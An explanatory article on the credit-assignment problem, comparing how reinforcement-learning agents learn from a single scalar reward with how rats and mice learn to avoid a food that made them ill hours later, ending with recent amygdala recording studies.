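# How animals learn which food made them ill, and why a single scalar reward makes such learning hard

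## What is credit assignment, and what is a scalar reward?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out what was responsible for an outcome, so that learning changes the right thing. Animals face it whenever something good or bad happens to them well after its cause. Programs also face it in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns by trial from a numerical reward. Psychologists have long studied one instance called taste aversion learning, in which an animal that fell ill after eating a food later rejects that food, sometimes after a single episode and with hours between the meal and the illness.

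Someone eats an unfamiliar dish at noon and is sick at six. The time between divides into 360 one-minute steps, each with its own events and choices, such as a coffee at one, the walk home at two, a quarrel on the telephone at three, and a slice of toast at half past five. If the dish caused the illness, the eater's liking for it should drop, and very little else should change. Coffee and toast should taste the same as before, and the route home should stay the same. The eater should also still be able to recognise the dish in order to refuse it.

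### The terms of reinforcement learning

The *agent* is whatever learns and makes the decisions, and everything outside it is the *environment*. The eater's stomach is usually counted as part of the environment, even though it is inside the body, because the eater cannot change it at will. At each time step t, the agent is in a *state* Sₜ, the information it bases its choice on, and takes an *action* Aₜ. One step later it receives a *reward* Rₜ₊₁, a single number that measures how good or bad things are. Its *policy*, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

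The standard theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. A living room looks the same at three o'clock whether or not the agent ate a bad meal at lunch, so a state that holds only what the agent can currently see leaves out the cause of its coming illness. To meet the assumption, the state must also include some memory of lunch.

Suppose the reward is 0 at every minute of the afternoon and −1 at six. This reward is scalar, meaning that it is a single number at each time step, whatever kind of event produced it. Nausea has a location in the body and a quality unlike that of other pains, but the −1 has only a sign and a size, and a twisted ankle could produce the same number. The agent may still be able to tell a sick stomach from a sore foot, because only the reward is limited to a single number, and the state can include both sensations.

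Agents of this sort try to maximise their *return*, the sum of rewards from a moment onward, with later ones usually weighted less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay after the first. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more later rewards count. In the example, the return at noon is −γ³⁵⁹ because the only nonzero reward arrives at the 360th step.

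*Value* is the return that the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

There is a matching value for actions, q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Agents rarely know these quantities and work with a running estimate, V. They can improve the estimate with the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, which is the reward received plus the discounted new value, minus the old value:

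δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

The error is positive when things turn out better than estimated and negative when they turn out worse. The simplest learning rule adds a fraction α of the error to the old estimate, so that V(Sₜ) becomes V(Sₜ) + αδₜ. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, presented this family of methods as a way of assigning credit. Older methods compared each prediction with the final outcome, while his compare it with the next prediction.

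Run the rule on the afternoon, with every estimate at zero to begin with. From noon until a minute before six all the TD errors are zero. At six the error is −1, and it applies to the state at 5:59. With α = 0.1 the estimate for that minute falls to −0.1. The estimate for sitting down to the dish is still zero. The arithmetic is correct at every step, and after one illness the agent has learnt something about being on the sofa. (Eligibility traces, fading records of recent events, let an error reach further back.)

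### Minsky's question

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the problem its name. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) observed that a game of chess ends in a win or a loss but involves a vast number of internal decisions, and he asked how a learner could divide the credit for success among them. He quoted his colleague Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" held enough information for a machine to learn anything from whole games in the time available. Newell proposed breaking the task into subgoals, so that each game would provide many smaller successes and failures to learn from.

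One way to assign credit is to divide it equally, so that if a million decisions went into the game, each would get a millionth. Minsky accepted that this works in special cases where the decisions are sufficiently independent, but he thought machines that worked this way could solve only weak problems.

Minsky's example of failure was a program Friedberg had written to learn to write other programs, each 64 instructions long, for a very simple simulated computer. It generated a candidate at random, ran it, and used the success or failure to make the individual instructions in it more or less likely in future. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky attributed the failure to credit assignment. A program works because groups of its instructions fit together, but Friedberg's scheme rewarded or penalized each instruction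 separately.

Sixty years later the informal idea has hardly changed, and there is still no precise definition. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects half a dozen later paraphrases of Minsky and finds that they agree in words, but that the mathematical nature of credit "remains poorly understood and defined". It proposes treating credit assignment as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The word "finite" matters because the eater has had only one lunch, while a learner with unlimited repetitions could average away almost any coincidence.

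Action values make influence more concrete. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1) and the alternative at noon was a harmless sandwich. The true value of eating the dish is then −1, and that of eating the sandwich is 0. At three o'clock, with the dish already eaten, answering the telephone and letting it ring both have a value of −1, because neither can change what happens at six. Anyone who knew the true action values could therefore see that the choice at noon mattered and the telephone call did not. But an agent has to estimate these values from experience, which requires it to have already connected the illness with lunch rather than with the telephone.

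### Which moment, and which part

*Temporal credit assignment* means finding which earlier moment, event or action caused an outcome. Sutton used the term in the title of his 1984 dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* gives a simple example in which an agent takes the critical action at time 12 and does not see the payoff until time 32.

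Now suppose the eater knows for certain that the choice at noon was to blame. At noon the eater recognised a dish on the menu, predicted that it would be pleasant, preferred it to the sandwich, and picked up a fork. All of these steps contributed to the mistake, but only some were at fault. The eater recognised the dish correctly and used the fork competently. *Structural credit assignment* is the problem of finding which part of the learner (perception, prediction, preference, or action) should change. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, describes it as assigning credit for an action's outcome to the many component structures, or internal decisions, that could have contributed to it.

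Authors define the structural problem differently. Pignatelli and colleagues use the term for assigning credit or blame to the individual parameters of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, and they leave that problem out of their survey. In work on teams of agents, the parts are whole agents that share one reward, and the problem is to determine which of them earned it. In Friedberg's work, the parts were the instructions in a program that succeeded or failed as a whole.

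The split between time and structure is not absolute either. Agogino and Tumer (2004), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, showed that one problem can be rewritten as the other. If the eater at 12:00, the eater at 12:01 and so on are treated as 360 members of a team that share one result, "which moment?" becomes "which member?". Algorithm designers can then carry a method across from one problem to the other. The two questions are still worth keeping apart for the eater, who can get one right and the other wrong. The eater might blame the right meal but change far too much in response, or make a suitably limited change but apply it to the liking for toast, which did not cause the illness.

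### Delay, selection and confinement

The afternoon contains three difficulties, and each can occur without the others.

*Delay* would be a problem even if nothing happened between noon and six. If the learner spent those hours alone in a dark, silent room, there would be only one candidate cause, but the learner would still need to have kept a record of it in a form that a signal six hours later could act on.

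A diner who tries a spoonful of each of twelve unfamiliar dishes at a buffet and is sick within the minute faces *selection* without delay. At most a few of the dishes caused the illness, but all twelve were eaten so recently that timing doesn't help identify which. The original example combines delay and selection. The toast at half past five came much closer to the illness than the dish did, so a learner that blames whatever came last will blame the toast. *The Credit Assignment Problem* points out a further obstacle to learning to act in general, which is that the learner never sees the consequences of actions it didn't take. Perhaps a virus was going round, and the learner would have fallen ill after eating the sandwich instead. A learner that only has to predict is better off, since whatever actually happened shows it what it should have predicted.

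Another problem is *confinement*, which means changing the response to one food without disturbing anything else the animal has learned. This can be hard even when the animal knows what made it ill and when, as when it eats a single new food and is sick at once. If the same internal machinery produces its liking for that food, its liking for every other food and its ability to recognize them all, then an adjustment large enough to put it off the food after one experience may disturb the rest. Small adjustments are safer, but they need many repetitions, and each one means eating the poisonous food again.

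### A goal and a teaching signal

"Scalar reward" has two meanings that arguments about it often run together.

In one sense, the scalar defines the goal. Reinforcement learning commonly rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In this sense, the −1 at six means that, other things being equal, a life with fewer such evenings is better. It does not specify how the agent is to find such a life. One could object to defining the goal this way on the grounds that health, company and good food cannot be measured on a single scale, or that some goals cannot be expressed as a sum.

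In the other sense the scalar is the signal that teaches, the quantity that directs the changes inside the learner. In many algorithms it enters as a multiplier. Each adjustable number θᵢ in the agent changes by

Δθᵢ = α · δ · zᵢ

where δ is the same for every part and zᵢ depends on what that part was doing beforehand. The formula already shows that a common signal need not produce a common change, because the zᵢ can differ. But every distinction between one part and another has to come from the zᵢ, since δ contributes none. An objection at this level would be that one δ, sent to the whole learner, is too poor a guide to what should change.

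A system's goal can differ from the signal that teaches it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s was meant to win games, a goal that gives one number per game, but it learned from a signal that arrived with each move. As Minsky recounted, Samuel had it score a position directly, score it again after searching many moves ahead, and use the difference between the two scores to correct its judgement. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, also separates the goal from the teaching signal. It starts from a single measure of error for the whole network and uses it to compute a different correction for each parameter. *The Credit Assignment Problem* gives the similar example of a company's profit. Profit is one figure, but a firm that understands its own production can trace a bad quarter to weak sales or high costs, and from there to a department.

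The view that any goal can be expressed as a single number may be compatible with the view that a single number is a poor teaching signal. The public dispute over whether reward is enough for intelligence depends partly on whether "reward" means the goal or the teaching signal. For the eater, "avoid evenings like this one" may be an adequate goal, but it is a separate question whether a bare −1 at six o'clock could teach anyone to avoid that dish and still enjoy toast.

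## Which cause do animals blame when they fall ill after a meal?

Animals that fall ill after a meal usually blame a taste, especially the taste of a food they had never eaten before. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory rats, because experimenters can independently control what a rat tastes and when it becomes ill.

*Taste, Sickness, and Learning*, by Davidson and Riley, describes one of the earliest studies, in which Charles Elton's group tried to control rats and mice with poison in wartime Britain. The animals often ate only a little of the bait, fell badly ill, recovered, and stopped eating it.

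John Garcia came across the same effect in the 1950s while studying what radiation does to rats. His rats drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber than from the glass bottles in their home cages. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, writes that Garcia suspected that the plastic was flavouring the water. He and two colleagues then gave rats saccharin-sweetened water during irradiation, and after a single session the rats avoided saccharin for over a month.

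### How long the gap can be

Those rats drank while the radiation was on. Garcia, Ervin and Koelling (1966) instead let rats drink saccharin and later injected them with apomorphine, a drug that causes nausea. The rats learned to avoid saccharin even when the injection came 75 minutes after the drink. Experiments with lights, sounds, food and shocks had led psychologists to expect little or no learning when two events were more than a few seconds apart.

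James Smith and his student David Roll extended the delay to 12 hours the following year. Spector (2019) describes the experiment in *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*. Thirsty rats got their water in one 20-minute session a day. One day they got a 0.1% saccharin solution instead, followed by 3.3 minutes of X-rays either 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours later. Control rats had the same routine without the radiation. A day later, all the rats were given both saccharin and plain water for 48 hours. Rats irradiated after 12 hours still avoided saccharin somewhat, though the effect was statistically marginal. When Smith and Roll used 4% sucrose instead of saccharin, the longest delay that produced an aversion was six hours.

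With one-minute steps, as in the eater's afternoon, 12 hours is 720 steps. Nakai, Totani and colleagues (2020) report in *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* that Etscorn and Stephens produced an aversion with twice that delay, by pairing a taste once with an injection of the anticancer drug cyclophosphamide 24 hours later. Such experiments measure the delay up to the injection, so the sickness may begin even later.

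The aversion weakens as the delay between taste and illness grows, but there is no fixed cut-off. The longest delay that still produces an aversion depends on the taste, the illness and the test. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, cite their own finding that rats poisoned six hours after drinking 10% sucrose acquired no significant aversion to it. Kwok and Boakes (2015), in *Taste aversion learning despite long delays*, note that learning is also weaker when the gap is under half an hour, for example when taste and illness come together.

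Nachman found that rats can learn to avoid a drink because of its temperature. A cold drink warms to body temperature soon after the rat swallows it, so the rat could not still have felt the cold when the illness began. Kwok and Boakes think this is the best answer to sceptics, who suggested that a taste might linger in the mouth or come back up from the stomach, so that it is still present when the nausea starts and there is no real delay between the two.

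### Tastes before sights and sounds

A rat that falls ill an hour or more after drinking has also seen, heard and touched many things in that time. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats were equally likely to blame any of these. They set up a drinking spout so that each lick delivered saccharin-flavoured water and set off a flashing light and a clicker. They made some of the rats ill and gave others a shock to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The sick rats avoided the sweet water but kept drinking plain water that came with the flashes and clicks, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

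Which cue the rats avoided more depended on the punishment, and a difference in how noticeable the cues were or how harsh the punishments were would not explain this. If saccharin had simply been more noticeable than the light and noise, both groups would have avoided it more. If illness had simply been a harsher punishment than shock, the sick rats would have shown the stronger aversion to both cues. Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968), in *Cues*, found the same pattern with food pellets that differed in size or flavour. Rats learned to connect flavour with illness and size with pain, but not the other way round.

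Neither study had a control group, and it took 15 years for an experiment to correct this. Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland pointed out in 1976 that sickness might just make a rat wary of tastes in general, and shock might make it easily startled by lights and noises, without the rat learning to associate the events. Domjan and his student Van Miller showed that such effects exist but wear off within hours. They then ran a version of the experiment that ruled these effects out. Each rat had a single session in which its licks produced either a light or a taste, followed by an injection of lithium chloride (which causes nausea), a shock, or a harmless injection of salt water. The next day the rats that had been sick got the shock and those that had been shocked got the lithium, so both groups had experienced both before the test. Rats avoided the taste almost completely if illness had followed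 it, and the light if shock had followed it. The other two combinations produced no sign of learning.

Adult rats might have learned this bias from experience, since every meal pairs a taste with some feeling in the gut. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested one-day-old pups. The pups' eyes and ears had not yet opened, so they used the feel of a cardboard floor in place of light and noise. The pups already connected taste with illness and texture with shock.

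"Taste" here means whatever identifies food, including its temperature and texture. The most important cue varies between species. In a thesis on quail and guinea pigs, Martin treated colour as the more salient cue for the quail, which drank blue water, and taste as the more salient cue for the guinea pigs.

For the eater who was sick at six, this preference removes the walk home and the telephone quarrel from the list of possible causes, leaving the dish, the coffee and the toast.

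### New foods before familiar ones

Rats are wary of foods they have not met before (neophobia), and they are quick to blame a new food for an illness. If a rat drinks one novel and one familiar solution before it gets sick, it acquires a much stronger aversion to the novel one. Kalat and Rozin cite three studies in which this happened even though the rats drank the familiar solution closer to the illness. A learner that relied on recency alone would wrongly blame the familiar solution in these cases.

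A food can become familiar after very little exposure. Kalat and Rozin let rats drink a protein solution, casein hydrolysate, for 20 minutes. On a later day, they let the rats drink it again and poisoned them half an hour afterward. When later given a choice between the solution and water, these rats drank more of the solution than rats that had first tasted it on the day of the poisoning. One earlier exposure reduced the aversion about as much as seven did, and an exposure three weeks before the poisoning worked about as well as one the day before.

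Familiarity does not give complete protection, and under suitable conditions rats can learn strong aversions to foods they know. But the difference can be large. The Transmitter's *'It must be something I ate' is hard-wired into the brain* reports an experiment in which mice drank Kool-Aid and received a nausea-inducing drug 30 minutes later. Mice new to the flavour developed a strong aversion to it. Mice that already knew it showed the same signs of sickness but did not develop the same aversion. (Recordings from their brains also differed between new and familiar flavours.)

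### Other foods eaten during the delay

Sam Revusky proposed in 1971 that delay weakens learning only because other events compete with the target taste to become associated with illness. These events compete only to the extent that they are strong and relevant. A rat waiting for a shock is surrounded by sights and sounds that are plausible causes of the shock, but between a drink and an illness it may taste nothing else. On this account, rats can learn over long delays because they tend to associate illness with tastes, and few other tastes occur during the delay.

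To test this, he gave rats 2 ml of saccharin solution, gave them either vinegar or water 15 minutes later, and injected them with lithium 75 minutes after the saccharin. When the rats later chose between saccharin and coffee, those that had drunk vinegar showed a weaker aversion to saccharin, and stronger vinegar weakened it more.

Kwok and Boakes have since worked out what makes a competitor effective. In their standard procedure, a rat drinks 8% sucrose, then gets five minutes' access to a sour drink (dilute hydrochloric acid), and gets a lithium injection 65 minutes after the sucrose. The acid weakens the aversion to sucrose more if the rat drinks it close to the injection or in the same chamber as the sucrose. It weakens the aversion less if the rat has had two days of earlier experience with it, but this effect disappears if ten days pass between that experience and the illness. Moving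 the rat to an unfamiliar place can also weaken the aversion, provided the move comes immediately before the injection.

So timing matters, but mostly as one factor among several. The toast at half past five is more likely to be blamed because it was eaten recently, but less likely because it is familiar. An unfamiliar snack eaten at the same time could well be blamed instead of the dish.

### Does the rat run into interference, or learn that the food was safe?

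If Revusky was right, a rat should still learn an aversion after any delay in which it tastes nothing else. Kalat and Rozin objected that the learning weakens as the delay grows, even with no other tastes available. They proposed that the rat treats a new food as possibly dangerous, then gradually learns that it is safe as the hours pass without illness. On this account, after six hours the rat still remembers the sucrose, since it can remember a solution for three weeks, but it has mostly learned that the sucrose is safe.

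In one experiment, rats drank a solution half an hour before being poisoned, four hours before, or at both times. If the four-hour delay weakens learning because the memory fades, the second drink should refresh the memory, and rats that drank twice should develop at least as strong an aversion as those that drank only at half an hour. If the delay weakens learning because the rats learn in the meantime that the solution is safe, the second drink should not undo that, and their aversion should be weaker.

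The rats that drank twice behaved like the four-hour group. In one experiment with casein hydrolysate, they later drank a median of 7.5 ml, compared with 5.75 ml for rats poisoned four hours after a single drink and 17 ml for rats poisoned after a full day. The half-hour group drank significantly less than the rats that drank twice. Kalat and Rozin found the same difference in a repeat with casein and in experiments with sucrose and salt. No other taste came between the two drinks, so interference does not predict the result.

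This is good evidence that an uneventful first encounter with a taste makes a rat less likely to blame it for a later illness. It is weaker evidence that the same process causes the decline after a single drink. Kalat and Rozin inferred that from the similarity of the two groups. They also admitted that the rat may learn that the taste predicts nothing, rather than that it is safe.

In another experiment often mentioned in this dispute, Rozin and Ree anaesthetised rats between the taste and the poison, and found that the rats could then learn across even longer delays than usual. Both accounts can explain this result, because an unconscious rat meets few competing events and has little chance to learn that its last meal was harmless. The result is evidence only against the idea that the memory passively decays.

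The vinegar experiment is harder to explain by learned safety. The rat has no obvious reason to think saccharin is safer because it also drank vinegar, and Kalat and Rozin listed this kind of interference among the facts their theory could explain only with further assumptions. They accepted that Revusky was probably partly right.

Defenders of interference can say that the interval is never empty. Kwok and Boakes point out that laboratory rats usually have their ordinary chow throughout, and that smells or sights may remind them of other foods. To test the effect of a reminder, they first paired an almond flavour with the sour drink. After two pairings, almond-flavoured water during the delay weakened the aversion to sucrose more than it did in rats that had met the two flavours separately, but after six pairings the difference reversed. Domjan had complained in 1985 that nobody had identified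 the competing events in a typical experiment, so interference explained the effect of delay only after the fact. The day-old pups are a further problem for Revusky. They connected taste with illness when the injection came immediately but not when it came 30 minutes later, so a preference for tastes is not enough to produce long-delay learning.

Interference and safety learning both happen, and both could easily affect the same rat. Researchers have not settled how much each contributes to the decline over a few uneventful hours.

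### Innocent foods

In these experiments, researchers made rats ill with X-rays or an injection, but nearly every rat wrongly blamed saccharin and avoided it.

People also blame food for illnesses it did not cause. EBSCO's *Taste aversion* describes how the psychologist Martin Seligman ate steak with béarnaise sauce and six hours later fell violently ill with stomach flu. Afterwards he could not bear the sauce, but he had no trouble with the steak, the white plates, or the opera he had attended in between.

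In the late 1970s, Ilene Bernstein, at the University of Washington, studied the error in children with cancer, who could blame a food for sickness caused by chemotherapy. Children on chemotherapy often went off foods they had eaten around the time of treatment. Bernstein gave some of them an unusually flavoured ice cream just before a treatment that would make them sick. When she offered it again, they ate less of it than children who had eaten it without chemotherapy afterwards, or who had received chemotherapy without the ice cream. She needed the second comparison because chemotherapy alone could have reduced a child's appetite for all food.

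Bernstein and her colleagues then used the mistake to protect children's normal diets. If a child ate a novel food before treatment, the child tended to develop an aversion to that food rather than to their normal foods. Davidson and Riley call the novel food a "dietary scapegoat". It works because aversions form easily to novel foods and because the novel food competes with the child's normal foods for association with the illness.

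A learner that worked out causes would not have blamed the ice cream, because the treatment fully explained the sickness. Animals seem instead to have a strong *prior*, an expectation about likely causes that they hold before the illness occurs. Christopher Zimmerman, who ran the Kool-Aid experiment, used the same word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new food is ten times as likely as a familiar one to cause sickness. An animal that eats one new food and four familiar ones, and always blames the new one, will be right in 10 out of 14 cases in which one of those foods was responsible. It will be wrong every time chemotherapy causes the sickness, because it does not consider the treatment as a possible cause.

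Such a rule is also safer, because an animal that wrongly rejects a food can usually eat something else, while one that needs several illnesses to identify a poison may not survive them.

### A special kind of learning?

Garcia's results met much disbelief because the dominant theories treated cues as interchangeable and required the consequence to follow within seconds. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper on bright, noisy water. He later called the editors and reviewers "neophobic creatures". The psychologist M. E. Bitterman criticized the work in *Science* in 1975 for lacking controls, but forty years later Domjan judged that none of the criticisms had held up.

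The larger claim, that taste aversion is a special kind of learning, has held up less well. Garcia thought it belonged to a separate "gut defence system", and Rozin and Kalat (1971) argued more generally that learning mechanisms differ with the situation. But other kinds of learning also work better with novel cues and suffer when cues compete, and animals can learn to fear something after one shock. Davidson and Riley describe how researchers came to see taste aversion as one of many examples of evolution shaping what a species learns easily.

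The long delay is still unusual. According to Domjan, nobody has found learning across delays of four to six hours in other situations. The closest to an exception is Lett's report that rats learned which arm of a maze to choose when the food came 24 hours later, but other researchers have long questioned whether that result is reliable. Nakai and colleagues report a version of taste aversion in pond snails, but with delays of minutes.

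Kwok and Boakes offer a way to combine a special bias with ordinary learning. They suggest that nausea reactivates memories of recent events, and reactivates memories of food most strongly. Each memory then becomes linked to nausea by a standard rule, which Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. In simplified form it is

ΔVᵢ = aᵢ(λ − ΣV)

where Vᵢ is the strength of the link for memory i, aᵢ is how readily that memory forms one, λ is the maximum that the illness can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the links so far. The term in brackets is a prediction error, and it is the same for every memory, like the δ in the learning rule for artificial agents. All the selectivity is in the aᵢ.

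The rule also accounts for interference if sickness comes in several bouts. With λ = 1 and a = 0.3 for sucrose, the link for sucrose is 0.3 after the first bout of nausea and 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51 after the second. If the animal also has a sour drink with a = 0.5, the first bout gives links of 0.3 and 0.5. This leaves an error of 0.2 for the second bout, so sucrose ends at 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. With a single bout, sucrose would have ended at 0.3 with or without the sour drink. Kwok and Boakes call the proposal speculative, and it takes the preference for food memories as given.

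## How does the brain link the illness to the earlier meal?

Kwok and Boakes inferred from behaviour alone that nausea reactivates memories of recent food. Recordings from mice have since shown something very similar in the amygdala, a brain structure that helps animals learn what to fear and avoid. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) found that a sickness signal from the gut reactivates the nerve cells that responded to a new flavour half an hour earlier.

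They built their work on the Kool-Aid experiment described above, in which mice that fell ill came to avoid the flavour only if it was new. The mice drank up to 1.2 ml, and those that already knew the flavour had drunk it on each of the four previous days. Thirty minutes later, the researchers injected them with either lithium chloride or harmless salt water. Two days after the injection, they gave each mouse a bottle of Kool-Aid and a bottle of water for half an hour and weighed what it drank from each. The aversion persisted in repeat tests on the next two days.

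Both groups drank the same amount of the same liquid and then had the same injection. Any consistent difference between their brains should therefore come from what they had drunk on earlier days, so comparing them was a good way to look for the cells responsible for the learning.

### Where flavour and sickness meet

Active brain cells make a protein called FOS, so a stain for FOS shows which cells were recently active. The researchers killed some mice an hour after they drank, some an hour after the lithium injection, and some an hour after they drank Kool-Aid again two days later. They made each brain transparent, stained it, and used software to count the marked cells, about 259,000 per brain. Each combination of stage and flavour had 12 mice.

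A new flavour produced more activity than a familiar one in the amygdala and in the areas of cortex that process taste and smell. The familiar flavour produced more in regions such as the lateral septum, the ventral hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. While the mice were drinking, the new flavour produced more activity in about as many regions as the familiar one did. Once they were ill, the balance across the brain shifted towards the new flavour, and the shift was still present two days later. The new flavour produced more activity at all three stages in a group of 12 amygdala regions, most notably the central amygdala.

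That makes the central amygdala a good candidate for where a record of the flavour and the signal of sickness come together. The maps can't prove this, because each brain provides only one snapshot. The central amygdala could be active during both the meal and the illness, but with different cells responding each time.

The maps also showed that the lateral septum responded to familiar flavours more strongly than any other region did, so the researchers used a drug to activate it in mice that were drinking a new flavour. These mice learned a weaker aversion, and sickness produced less activity in their central amygdala. Kalat and Rozin had argued that when a rat eats a food safely, it learns something that protects against a later aversion to that food. The lateral septum's response to familiar food and its ability to weaken an aversion fit their theory, although the experiment does not show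 what the region contributes in ordinary learning.

### The sickness pathway

The sickness signal reaches the amygdala through cells in the parabrachial nucleus, in the hindbrain. They are called CGRP neurons, after a molecule they make (calcitonin gene-related peptide). Richard Palmiter's group at the University of Washington showed that these cells carry sickness signals from the gut. Their activity can't identify the food responsible, because "they respond to everything that's bad", as Palmiter says in Science News' *Mouse brains hint at why it's so hard to forget food poisoning*.

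Zimmerman and colleagues confirmed that lithium chloride activates CGRP neurons in living mice. In brain slices, they found that these neurons connect directly to cells in the central amygdala, which respond about 6 milliseconds after a pulse.

The researchers then used a laser instead of lithium. They genetically altered the CGRP neurons of mice to respond to light, then stimulated these neurons in short bursts for 45 minutes, starting 30 minutes after the drink. The mice learned to avoid the Kool-Aid if it was new, but not if it was familiar. Stimulating only the ends of the CGRP neurons' fibres, inside the central amygdala, also produced a strong aversion to the new flavour. With a laser, the experimenter also knows when the signal starts, whereas sickness from an injection or spoiled food comes on at an uncertain time.

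When the researchers instead inhibited the same fibre endings from a minute before a lithium injection until well into the illness, the aversion was weaker, though it did not disappear. CGRP neurons also connect to other regions, including the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, and these probably account for some of the learning that remained. Mice also learned less when the researchers had destroyed their CGRP neurons weeks earlier.

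Across the brain, laser stimulation and lithium produced very similar patterns of FOS. Both activated more cells in the central amygdala when the mouse had just drunk something new. The extra cells belonged to the same genetic types as the others, so the stronger response after a new flavour does not seem to depend on a special class of cell.

### Three ways to bridge half an hour

The flavour and the alarm both reach the central amygdala, but 30 minutes apart. Zimmerman and colleagues considered three ways in which the cells there might connect them:

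1. The cells that respond to the flavour stay active throughout the delay and are still firing when the sickness signal arrives.
2. Those cells fall quiet, and the sickness signal reactivates them.
3. The sickness signal activates other cells, which become part of the memory of the flavour later on.

To decide between these possibilities, the researchers had to follow the same cells from the meal to the illness and on to the next meal. They implanted probes carrying hundreds of tiny electrodes in the central amygdala of eight mice and recorded 1,104 neurons, though some of these were small clusters of neighbouring cells that the recordings could not separate. Each mouse drank unfamiliar Kool-Aid from one spout and water from another, at about the same rate. The researchers then moved it to a chamber of a different shape for the delay, so that they would not mistake a response to the drinking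 place for a response to the drink. They turned on the laser after the mouse had been there for 30 minutes.

During drinking, 34% of the neurons responded more strongly to Kool-Aid than to water, and 11% responded more strongly to water. In a separate experiment with cherry Kool-Aid, only 17% of neurons responded to the flavour once it had become familiar.

Almost all the neurons became less active when the drinking stopped, including the flavour cells, which had responded to Kool-Aid. This is strong evidence against the idea that flavour cells keep firing until the illness comes. When the laser came on, the flavour cells fired again, while the water cells and the cells with no preference changed little. The flavour cells responded to each three-second burst as it came, which suggests that the CGRP neurons were driving them directly rather than through a slow change in how the mouse felt.

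The researchers saw a similar result when they stimulated only the fibre endings in the amygdala, and when they used lithium chloride to make the mice ill. In four mice that had lost their CGRP neurons, lithium no longer activated the flavour cells more than other cells.

The researchers also trained a program to work out from a mouse's neural activity whether the mouse was drinking Kool-Aid, drinking water or doing neither. The program made 4 mistakes in 720 when tested on drinking sessions. They then ran it on the activity recorded half an hour later, during the laser bursts. It often classified this activity as Kool-Aid and rarely as water.

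However, the program could choose only among these three categories. If every pleasant new flavour produced roughly the same pattern in the central amygdala, the program would label that pattern Kool-Aid too, so the result does not show that sickness reactivates the pattern for grape in particular. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that they do not know how specific the reactivation is when an animal has recently tasted several flavours.

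None of the recorded mice had a new food and a familiar one in the same meal, so the recordings don't show what happens in the eater who had an unfamiliar dish at noon with coffee and toast. Sickness at six might reactivate only the cells for the dish, or it might also reactivate those for the coffee and toast. The effect may be weaker for the coffee and toast, since familiar flavours have fewer cells in the central amygdala to begin with. The mice also never had several new foods at once, as the diner at the buffet did with twelve new dishes.

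### What has changed by the next day

A day later, the recorded mice drank Kool-Aid and water again. The researchers tracked 939 neurons across both days, of which 265 had preferred Kool-Aid the first time. On average, these 265 responded about as strongly as before. The tenth of them that had responded most to the laser now responded more strongly to Kool-Aid, and the rest hardly changed. That tenth is only about 26 neurons across eight mice, but the more a Kool-Aid-preferring neuron had responded to the laser, the more its response to Kool-Aid tended to grow.

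Neurons that had preferred water, or neither drink, showed no such relationship. If the illness had recruited these neurons into the memory, the ones that responded strongly to the laser should have begun to respond to Kool-Aid. They did not, so Zimmerman and colleagues rejected the idea that other cells join the memory later.

The average response held steady in the mice that became ill, but without an illness it fades. Seven mice drank cherry Kool-Aid on three consecutive days and stayed well. By the third day, fewer of their neurons responded to it, the original flavour cells responded less, and the overall pattern of activity had become much more like the pattern for water. The comparison with the sick mice is not exact, since the healthy ones had an extra drinking session and an extra day between recordings. Mice without CGRP neurons make a fairer comparison because they had the same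 drinks and the same lithium injection as normal mice. Their flavour cells responded less the next day, while those of the normal mice did not.

The fading looks like a neural counterpart to learned safety, and it could help explain why one uneventful drink protects a rat against a later aversion. It can't settle the debate over why learning weakens during the hours after a single drink, because these recordings compared the response between days and didn't track it hour by hour.

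These experiments don't show how far the reactivation itself causes the aversion. The researchers turned the whole sickness pathway on or off, which changed both the reactivation and the learning. Cells with strong connections from CGRP neurons may change as a side effect, while the memory that keeps the mouse away from Kool-Aid forms mostly somewhere else, such as the taste cortex, where other researchers have found changes after aversion learning. A much stronger test would be to silence only the flavour cells during the illness and see whether the mouse still learned. The researchers did not do this, but Zimmerman told The Transmitter in 2025 that he and his colleagues were testing the causal link.

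### What marks the cells in the meantime?

If reactivation is the mechanism, it makes the problem of delay much easier. The brain doesn't have to keep the flavour active all afternoon, or work back through 360 minutes of events. When the alarm arrives, the flavour cells fire along with it, so an ordinary process that links things happening at the same time could do the rest. (Some learning algorithms also recall past states when an outcome arrives.)

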